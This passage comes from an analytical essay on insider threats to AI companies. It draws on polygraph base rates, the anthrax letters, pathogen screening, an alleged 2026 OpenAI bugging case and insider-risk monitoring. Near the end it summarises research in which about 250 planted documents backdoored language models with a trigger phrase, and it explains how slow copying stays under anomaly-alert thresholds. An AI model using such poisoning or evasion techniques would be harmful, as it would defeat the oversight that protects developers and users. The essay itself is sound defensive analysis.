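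In May 2026 the Department of Energy announced in *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) that these rules would expire after five years unless it renewed them. The department has since withdrawn that measure but is pursuing the same plan through the ordinary public comment process, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

### Lie detectors and base rates

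A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's bodily responses, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. Fear of being caught can change these responses, but so can an honest person's anxiety about the test. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with particular attention to employee screening.

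The committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All of them tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and the committee thought their quality fell far short of what was desirable. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to beat them. It added that screening is almost certainly less accurate.

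One reason is that the questions in a screening test have to be vague. If an examiner asks whether you have ever revealed secret information, you may remember a careless remark and react as though you were lying. An AI developer would have the same trouble if asked whether they had ever knowingly made a model less safe, since ordinary research involves many compromises.

As an example, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.90 means a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person nine times out of ten. The examiner still has to choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

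| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive setting, only about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, about 1 in 20 is, but most of the spies pass and can keep spying. The committee called this an unacceptable choice for the Department of Energy.

The problem isn't peculiar to lie detectors. As the National Research Council explains, the numbers of missed offenders and false alarms depend on a test's accuracy, on where the examiner sets the threshold and on the base rate. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of offenders whom the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags. Then:

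share of flagged people who are guilty = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the committee's example *b* is 0.001. At the sensitive setting *h* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so the share is 0.5 per cent. Even if the test caught all ten spies, the share would rise only to 0.6 per cent, because nearly everyone who takes the test is innocent. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test could flag only about 1 in 1,250 innocent people, instead of about 1 in 6.

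Raising the base rate works much better. When investigators had narrowed the search to Fuchs and Peierls, the base rate was one in two, so failing a test with the same error rates would have raised a suspect's probability of guilt from 50 to 83 per cent. A mediocre test can therefore help investigators choose between two suspects even though it is nearly useless for searching an entire laboratory.

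### Five offenders among 5,000 AI staff

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom five would commit rogue design, which is again a base rate of one in 1,000. With the same error rates, the sensitive setting would catch four of the five and flag about 800 innocent people. The strict setting would flag about 20 innocent people but catch only one of the five.

The figure of five offenders is an assumption. If there were only one, the sensitive setting would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every offender caught, and if there were none, it would still flag 800 people.

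Repeating the test every year, as the Human Reliability Program does with its reviews, would add to the false alarms. If each year's errors were independent, 58 per cent of innocent staff would fail at least once in five years. In practice the same nervous people would probably fail repeatedly, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but they would remain under it almost permanently. The committee also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that resemble deception, so they might be falsely flagged more often.

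American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, but the arithmetic applies equally to background checks and to software that scores employees' messages. A company might achieve a much lower false alarm rate with a monitor that looks for one specific act, such as copying the weights to an outside computer. A low rate would be harder to achieve when looking for rogue design, which can look like ordinary work.

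If each alarm took one investigator a week to follow up, 800 alarms would occupy about 17 investigators for a year, which a large AI company could afford. It would be harder to ensure that the investigators could recognise an offender. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test is available for patients who test positive. The committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. MI5 cleared Fuchs when he went to Harwell, even though he was the only person it had to investigate.

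### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of screening reply that a test can be useful even if it catches few people by itself, because it may deter employees from breaking the rules, discourage unsuitable people from applying, and lead people to confess. The committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some value for these purposes, but it attributed that value to people's belief in the test. That belief can be stronger than the evidence justifies, so someone who has read the committee's findings has less reason to fear the test.

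Deterrence would also work better on some offenders than on others. An intern tempted to spoil a rival's experiment might well decide against it to protect their career. But Fuchs believed the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb, and people who act on conviction may accept the risk of being caught. They also have the strongest reason to learn countermeasures, such as deliberately altering their bodily responses. The committee found that some countermeasures can work under laboratory conditions and warned that they could seriously undermine any value the screening has.

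Skardon got a confession from Fuchs through patient conversation, but the FBI got none from Hall. Codebreakers had identified both men as suspects before they were interrogated. An examiner who screens thousands of people has no such lead, and may hear many admissions of minor misconduct unrelated to spying.

The defenders' best argument is that a test can be one signal among several. Suppose everyone who failed the sensitive test at the AI company took a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent. On average, about three offenders and 128 innocent people would fail both, or 40 false alarms for each offender instead of 200. But independence is a generous assumption, since someone trained to stay calm might pass both tests, and an anxious employee might fail both. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods this way, but found no serious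 studies of how well it works for security screening.

The committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason for further investigation, never as grounds for dismissal. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

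### The two-person rule

American nuclear weapons plants have another protection that doesn't require anyone to guess who is disloyal. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) prohibits anyone from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone. Two people must be present unless an approved security system, such as a double lock, protects the weapon. Both must be certified in the Human Reliability Program, understand the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act, and be in a position to respond.

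The rule is stricter for the most vulnerable stages, such as when the conventional explosive that sets off the bomb is exposed. A lone person may not come within about six feet. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, and the team carries it out and then records that it is complete. Both members watch everything and share responsibility for safety.

This avoids much of the base-rate problem because the second person checks a colleague's actions rather than their character. In the imaginary company with five offenders among 5,000 staff, about one in 1.25 million randomly chosen pairs would consist of two offenders. The protection is weaker if offenders can choose their partners or recruit them, so a company would have to assign reviewers itself.

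An AI company could require two people to approve every change to the training data and code, and to be present whenever anyone handles the weights. The nuclear workers follow a written procedure, so a wrong step is easy to recognise, but AI researchers are often trying something new, and their changes can be long and hard to understand. A reviewer who approves a change after a quick glance adds little protection. The rule also would not stop a chief executive who can give orders to both people.

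## Biodefence researchers and the anthrax letters of 2001

Scientists who study dangerous germs have more in common with AI researchers than bomb assemblers do. Most of their work is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities that share materials and results freely. Until 2001 the United States did little to vet them. That changed after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was one of the Army's anthrax experts.

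### The letters and the investigation

In September and October 2001 at least five envelopes containing anthrax spores went to news organisations and two US senators, with notes that imitated Islamist extremists. Five people died, two of them postal workers, and 17 others fell ill. One contaminated sorting centre stayed closed until 2005.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes a seven-year investigation of 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. For a time suspicion fell publicly on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had had access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters, seemed to know how to spread it by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. All of this had an innocent explanation, since many people at the institute had access to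 the strain, biodefence experts often devised such attacks for training exercises, and Hatfill had a persistent infection.

Investigators ruled him out only when new genetic tests pointed to a single flask of spores, kept in rooms he had never had access to. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, had created and looked after the flask. Just before each mailing, he had worked alone in that laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason for it. The department thought he also had a motive, because his anthrax vaccine programme was failing and the attacks revived it.

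Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so his guilt is the government's conclusion and was never tested in court. The FBI asked for an outside review of its science, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic results consistent with Ivins's flask but not conclusive, because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The committee also saw no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the attacker needed, whereas the Department of Justice had counted Ivins among the very few researchers able to make such pure spores. The committee did not review the rest of the case, such as the late nights, and took no view on anyone's guilt.

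### Warning signs that nobody followed up

In 2009 a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatrists and other specialists, to study Ivins's psychiatric history. According to CBS News' *Panel*, they found that he already had a long record of mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980. That record would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if officials had known about it. In *Lessons not learned*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Culp (2013) adds that Ivins had committed several burglaries without being caught and had told only his psychiatrists about them.

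Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, but he gave officials some clues. NTI's *Risky Business* reports several from a talk by Schouten, a panel member. *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack*, by the security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2017), describes what colleagues noticed.

| Warning sign | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| He named a former psychiatrist on disclosure forms | Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records | CBS News |
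| He wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder | Nobody asked what he meant | NTI |
| His therapists sent letters | Officials did not read them, because they were long and illegible | NTI |
| He repeatedly gave the Army permission to see his psychiatric records | The Army never looked | Culp |
| He emailed a colleague about his paranoia and imagined the headline "Paranoid man works with deadly anthrax" | Nobody reported it | Bunn and Sagan |
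| An employee told his boss she was afraid he would attack her | The boss took no action | Bunn and Sagan |

Even if Ivins was innocent, these failures count against the fourth premise, that someone with authority acts in time, because the Army failed to look more closely at a man who handled anthrax when it had good reason to.

Therapists, clearance officials, managers and colleagues each saw some of the signs, and many of the colleagues put Ivins's behaviour down to harmless eccentricity. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) uses the case of Nidal Hasan to show that people can ignore even blatant signs. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombing for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have required a long and cumbersome procedure, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Two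 offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist.

False alarms can also wear down the people who respond to them. Bunn and Sagan describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at a Tennessee nuclear facility in 2012. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. If an AI company's monitoring software flags hundreds of innocent people, its investigators could start closing every case after a quick look.

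The behavioural panel also said that the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented. This much stronger claim depends on Ivins's guilt and on hindsight, because the panel already knew whose file to read. The panel did not compare Ivins with other scientists who had troubling records and never hurt anyone, so its findings do not show how many of them the same standard would have excluded. The panel's own members rejected the idea of a bioterrorist profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

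Bunn and Sagan cite a statistic with the same weakness. In one study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, 97 per cent had already worried supervisors or colleagues. This suggests that offenders often show warning signs, but a manager can't tell how suspicious to be without knowing how many honest employees also worry their colleagues.

Action came late even after investigators had grounds to suspect Ivins. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Despite his demons, Ivins remained in high-security lab* reports that he stayed in his job although government scientists had linked anthrax in his laboratory to the letters by 2005. In July 2008 he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the review panel believed that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment prevented a mass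 shooting. An explicit threat is much easier to act on than odd behaviour, but few people planning rogue design are likely to make one.

### The checks introduced after the letters

Before 2001, the rules on dangerous pathogens dealt mainly with shipping. Anyone who sent or received a listed germ or toxin, known as a select agent, had to register and report the transfer. According to the National Academies, the government had no systematic record of which laboratories held these agents. David Franz, a former commander of Ivins's institute, said on Texas Public Radio (2008) that most of its scientists had secret clearances, mainly so they could read classified documents. They did not need a clearance to handle anthrax.

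Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required every laboratory that possessed select agents to register, and everyone with unescorted access to pass a security risk assessment. Applicants gave their fingerprints and answered questions about crimes, drugs, mental health and military discharge, and officials searched federal databases for criminal records and links to terrorism. The law barred several groups:

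- people charged with or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and fugitives
- users of illegal drugs
- anyone whom the authorities had formally judged mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution
- people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces
- citizens of countries that sponsor terrorism, unless they were permanent US residents
- suspected terrorists and foreign agents

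The assessment was valid for five years. During that time, the FBI received an automatic notice if an approved person was arrested, and it had begun checking names against its databases about every six months.

Everyone at Ivins's institute went through screening after the attacks, and Ivins passed. Nobody had caught him for the burglaries, so a criminal records search could not have found them. The ban on mental illness covered formal rulings and commitments to an institution, not visits to a psychiatrist.

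Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the assessment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, took this as a sign that employers were already rejecting unsuitable people, or that the assessment was deterring them from applying. But the failure rate would also be low if the assessment missed people like Ivins.

### The argument over a national programme

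After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether biologists needed closer vetting. The most demanding option was a compulsory national programme like the Human Reliability Program for nuclear weapons staff. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against it.

The board's main reason was that it found little evidence that these methods could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can detect major disorders, but the board thought detecting malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It considered credit checks practically meaningless for a workforce ranging from graduate students to senior professors, since nobody knows how much debt makes a person a security risk.

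It also expected a national programme to do harm. Talented young scientists with other options might choose a field with fewer rules, and some research might leave the universities or the country. That would slow the development of vaccines and treatments. Researchers cut off from their peers might even be more likely to become a threat. The board judged from history that the risk of an insider attack was very likely quite small, so these losses could easily outweigh the programme's benefit.

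The board preferred to improve the existing assessment, for example by barring suspected domestic terrorists, and to build a "culture of responsibility" in which managers know their staff and colleagues report worrying behaviour. It recognised that students might hesitate to report a senior scientist, and said laboratories should make clear in advance whom to tell.

Culp objects that the board had little evidence for this culture either. The objection is strong, because the people around Ivins noticed a good deal and it made no difference. The board had also received no briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, and the behavioural panel did not publish its findings until two years later.

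Culp also asks why university scientists should be exempt from checks that government laboratories already applied to their own microbiologists. The Army used random drug tests, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, used annual psychological assessments. If an insider had killed 5,000 people instead of five, Culp argues, the public would consider the board's approach hopelessly naive. A worse disaster would justify accepting more false alarms for each offender caught, but it would not make the tests more accurate, and the board doubted that they would catch many offenders.

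The biologist Richard Ebright, whom Culp quotes, wanted psychological assessments, as well as video monitoring and a two-person rule for the most dangerous pathogens. The monitoring and the two-person rule fit the case better than the assessments. If Ivins was guilty, he apparently prepared the spores during those nights alone in the laboratory, and a camera or a second person might have stopped him without anyone reading his psychiatric files.

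Neither side had much data on recruitment. The board predicted that scientists would leave but did not measure whether they did. Culp finds "hardly any evidence" of a brain drain, and notes that staff at nuclear weapons sites and electronic intelligence agencies widely accept very intrusive monitoring. However, those staff chose to take the jobs, so their views are not evidence about the people who stayed away. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2010) refers to an expansion of facilities and resources for this research since 2001, so the first round of checks did not stop the field from growing, though it may have grown more slowly, or with less talented staff, than it would have without them.

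### Stricter rules for the worst pathogens

The list of select agents had grown from 46 in 1996 to 79 in 2008, according to *Trimming tiers*, a history of the list. The board complained that the same strict controls applied to all of them, although some were far less dangerous than others. In July 2010 President Obama signed *Executive Order 13546* (White House, 2010), which called for security in proportion to risk and as little disruption as possible to legitimate work. The order set up the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel to propose a top category, Tier 1, and ways to ensure that people with access to those agents were reliable. Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that the panel scored 82 agents against 20 criteria.

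The US health department then issued rules that reserved Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects (HHS, 2012). A laboratory that holds these agents must have a written plan for deciding who gets access and when to suspend or end it. The government also published guidance on judging whether staff are suitable, before they start and while they work there.

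Culp considers these rules far too weak because they leave nearly every important decision to the laboratory. The guidance lists worrying factors without explaining how to weigh them. It does not suggest involving a doctor or psychologist, and a laboratory could follow it and still fail to read a therapist's letter.

### From germs to code

An AI company could copy this tiered approach by reserving its closest checks for staff who can change or copy the weights of its most capable models. This would limit intrusion and false alarms. A government would find it harder to decide which AI work belongs in the top tier. Officials had a list of known germs to score, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI methods, and one drawn up today might soon be out of date.

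Reading employees' medical records is a less promising approach. The Ivins case is a good argument for it, since his psychiatrists knew things that no database contained. But routine reading could put people off treatment, as the nuclear programme's disclosure rule may do. An AI company also has an option that the Army lacked. Much of its employees' work leaves a digital record, so it can look for unexplained changes to a model before it asks about anyone's state of mind.

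Leaked model weights could be harder to trace than the anthrax was. Investigators linked the spores to Ivins's flask through a distinctive mixture of mutations, and even that match was not conclusive. A copied file of weights is identical to the original, so unless the company had secretly marked each copy, it could not tell from the file whose copy had leaked. It would have to rely on its access logs, which a skilled insider might be able to alter.

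Pathogens are physical objects in registered laboratories, which helps with monitoring, but only to a degree. NSABB pointed out that someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, which makes an inventory much less useful than it is for plutonium. Many select agents also occur in nature. Even so, turning a sample into a weapon takes skill and equipment, and according to the Department of Justice, Ivins used the institute's equipment. If the Army had removed him in 2000, he would have lost access to that equipment and the flask. An AI company that dismisses a developer can close their accounts, but the developer would keep their know-how and any code they had already copied, and could rent chips elsewhere.

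## Staff monitoring at AI companies and the OpenAI recording device

An AI company must know whom to suspect before it can close a developer's accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to identify a suspect in autumn 2026, after its staff found a hidden recorder in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors have charged a former engineer, who has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not rogue design, but the case is relevant to the second premise, that preparations leave visible signs, and the fourth, that someone with authority acts in time.

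### A recorder behind the television

Staff found the device around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room with the television to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

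OpenAI says its own AI models helped it understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. Its statement, which appears in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), does not describe the method, so it is hard to tell how much the models added to the ordinary detective work. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed the employee, an engineer, near it about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended that day, according to *OpenAI engineer charged with bugging executive conference room* (Campbell, 2026).

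Prosecutors also describe several other signs. The table shows who was in a position to notice each one.

| Alleged sign | Where it appeared | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of leadership meetings | A productivity tool | OpenAI |
| Searches about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who would meet its ministers | An AI tool for OpenAI staff | OpenAI |
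| Requests for help building a continuous recorder and encrypting a memory card | A chatbot account linked to his wife | The chatbot's operator |
| Frequent contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture | WhatsApp | The two people writing |
| One-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | Airline bookings | The airline |

OpenAI could see the searches, but people look up rooms and calendars at work every day. The searches became useful evidence only once the company knew about the device and could ask who had shown an interest in one particular room. As in the Fuchs case, narrowing the pool of suspects raised the base rate of guilt within it.

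The tickets are weaker evidence than they first appear. Prosecutors said the engineer had been "mere days" from fleeing. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation of the recorder and meant to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They also counted the airline bookings in his email since January 2021 and found that 96 of 138 were one-way, according to Oreskovic's *OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (2026). If that count is right, software that treated one-way tickets as a warning would have flagged him dozens of times before the alleged installation.

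### From discovery to trial

The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, nine days after staff found the device. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had coordinated his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. According to Campbell, the company gradually restricted his access to systems and offices, then suspended him, put him on leave and recovered his equipment. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

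This is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least when the suspect is an ordinary employee. But OpenAI had a physical object to show the FBI, and secretly recording other people's conversations is a familiar crime. If an engineer had added harmful examples to a training dataset, the company would have had to establish that the change was deliberate and then identify a law that it broke.

Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the engineer is not charged with espionage, and prosecutors had not said by late October what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report.

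A magistrate judge had already refused to release him, despite a $1 million bond that the Saudi government offered to guarantee. Prosecutors pointed out that his wife and baby son had left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets a Saudi military official had booked. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

The trial will begin on 20 January 2027. At a hearing in November, the trial judge worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). The case shows what OpenAI and the FBI were able to collect, but a jury has not yet heard both sides, and it remains unclear whether they drew the right conclusion from what they collected.

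### Years of warnings from staff

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to top executives and the board. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

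Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

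OpenAI had already tightened security. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners in some office areas, computers that never connect to the internet, and a rule that nothing may reach an outside network without explicit approval. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder.

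These accounts can all be true, because a company can guard its weights closely while leaving its code and meeting rooms exposed. The former employees spoke anonymously, and people who have left a company may remember its faults better than its improvements. The warnings still matter for the fourth premise, because several people noticed a weakness and told those in charge, who they say did too little about it for years.

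### The Google engineer's files

Google took much longer to discover Linwei Ding's uploads. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied the text into the Notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The first indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files.

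Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered to make the engineer its chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). He also founded his own company. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about the offer or the company he founded.

In early December 2023 Google noticed some new uploads. The indictment says Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of one of the companies. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. It also checked its cameras and discovered that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office door while Ding was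 in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, and the verdicts for theft still stand.

The signs were in Google's records for more than a year, so the second premise holds in this case. Google was slow to act because nobody connected the signs and its investigator accepted a plausible excuse. It still had a clear rule to apply once it looked, since an engineer has no legitimate reason to send such files to a private account.

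### How an insider-risk programme works

Companies try to catch people like Ding with an insider-risk programme, which combines several controls. The first is a background check, before a new engineer starts work, on identity, qualifications, previous jobs and criminal convictions. This can expose a false CV, but not an intention that the engineer has kept secret or forms after being hired.

The company then gives the engineer access only to the systems the job requires, a principle known as least privilege. Someone who works on a chatbot's voice features should not be able to open the weights of an unreleased model. Administrators have to review these permissions regularly, because people who change teams tend to keep their old ones.

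A log records everything engineers do on company systems, including logins, files opened, code changed and data sent elsewhere. Staff should not be able to edit the log of their own activity, because the most technically skilled could then erase the evidence.

Software searches the logs and sends alerts. Some alerts follow fixed rules, such as "tell us if anyone copies weights to an outside address". Others compare people with their own past behaviour. If an engineer opens an average of *m* files a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily variation) of *s*, the software can score a day on which they open *x* files as:

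score = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Suppose an employee copies an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 15. A day with 400 files would be 24 standard deviations above the average, far beyond an alert threshold of 4. But a thief could copy 20 extra files a day, stay only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and have 5,000 files after 250 working days. A lower threshold would catch more thieves, but it would also flag many more innocent employees who are working to a deadline.

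For the most sensitive actions, such as opening a set of weights or changing important code, software can enforce a version of the two-person rule used at nuclear plants.

Companies can also slow the copying of weights by limiting outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take about eleven and a half days to transfer, which gives investigators time to notice. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes limits of this kind, together with two-person authorisation for access to weights. Traffic limits are less effective if a thief can compress the model or carry away a disk.

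Finally, investigators read the alerts and decide which to pursue. They may check whether a manager assigned the unusual work, question the engineer, restrict their access or call the police. Software can only flag unusual activity, so much depends on the investigators' conversation with the engineer, as Google's experience with Ding shows.

### What RAND, the EU and the companies ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gave companies a common scale for security. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing employees and getting an accomplice hired. It then defines five levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

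| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up an insider-threat programme. These recommendations addressed theft, so a company could reach level 5 and still have a trusted employee training the model to do harm.

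The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Under this chapter, companies should name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They should check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could read or alter unreleased model weights, and train people to recognise and report insider threats. They should also check training data for signs of tampering, which is the measure most relevant to rogue design, although the code leaves companies to work out what tampering looks like.

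The companies' frameworks mostly follow RAND's emphasis on theft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels directly and recommends roughly level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for least-privilege access, layered defences and outside security audits when models reach its "High" capability level.

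In May 2025 Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* so that its third security standard did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could obtain, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The company was about to apply the standard to a model for the first time, and critics saw the change as weakening the requirements just before Anthropic had to meet them. The amendment was also an unusually frank and realistic admission, since the people who run a system are the hardest to keep out of it.

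### Harm done in the course of normal work

Many of these controls are designed to prevent theft by stopping people from taking material out of the company. A rogue designer doesn't need to take anything out, because they can build the harm into a model that the company then releases.

| Control | What might expose a thief | What might expose a rogue designer |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Undisclosed ties to a rival | Possibly nothing |
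| Least privilege | A request for unrelated files | Nothing, if altering the model is part of the job |
| Alerts | Large or unusual transfers | Nothing, if the edits are small and routine |
| Two-person approval | The second person asks why they need the weights | The second person understands the change and objects |
| Limits on copying | A slow transfer that someone notices | Nothing |
| Investigators' review | A file on a private account | An explanation that does not fit the results |

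The changes can be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a few planted documents. About 250 documents made each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted text made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. An engineer who handles millions of documents a day could add 250 without noticeably changing the totals that monitoring software tracks.

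Gibberish is a simple effect, however, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could give a much larger model a complicated hidden purpose, or that the effect would survive later training and testing. A designer with more ambitious aims might need more data and more attempts, and so leave more traces.

A trusted insider has already sabotaged ordinary software. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden way into other people's computers, with part of the malicious code disguised as test files. Jia Tan was authorised to publish new versions, so an alert for unauthorised access would not have caught this. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered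 the code after noticing that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long.

Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor by investigating an odd result in the finished product, and AI companies could look for harm in the same way. They could record where every batch of training data came from, have reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved changes, and retrain a small model without a suspect dataset to see whether its behaviour differs. These checks can also catch honest mistakes, which makes them easier to justify to staff than a search for traitors. They take up researchers' time, and work only if someone knows what good data and code should look like.

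The second premise is therefore much stronger for theft than for rogue design. The logs may record everything a designer does without showing that a change was malicious.

### How monitoring affects employees

More monitoring might deter people even if it catches few of them. Siegel, König and Lazar tested this in a meta-analysis of 70 separate groups of workers, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (2022). In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

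| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking or theft | 0.09 |

Monitored employees performed no better, felt slightly worse and broke slightly more rules. The correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking was 0.09, so monitoring accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. Rule-breaking may also lead to some of the monitoring, because managers have more reason to monitor a workplace where people already steal.

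A second meta-analysis, by Ravid and colleagues (2022), covered 94 samples with 23,461 workers. It also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers had more favourable attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel and colleagues tested whether monitoring causes misconduct. In one of their studies, they gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers attributed this to surveillance making people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when employees felt they were treated fairly.

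By contrast, *Cleaning House* (2015), by Pierce, Snow and McAfee, found benefits from monitoring at 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that searched till records for signs of theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Identifiable theft fell by about 22 per cent and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour.

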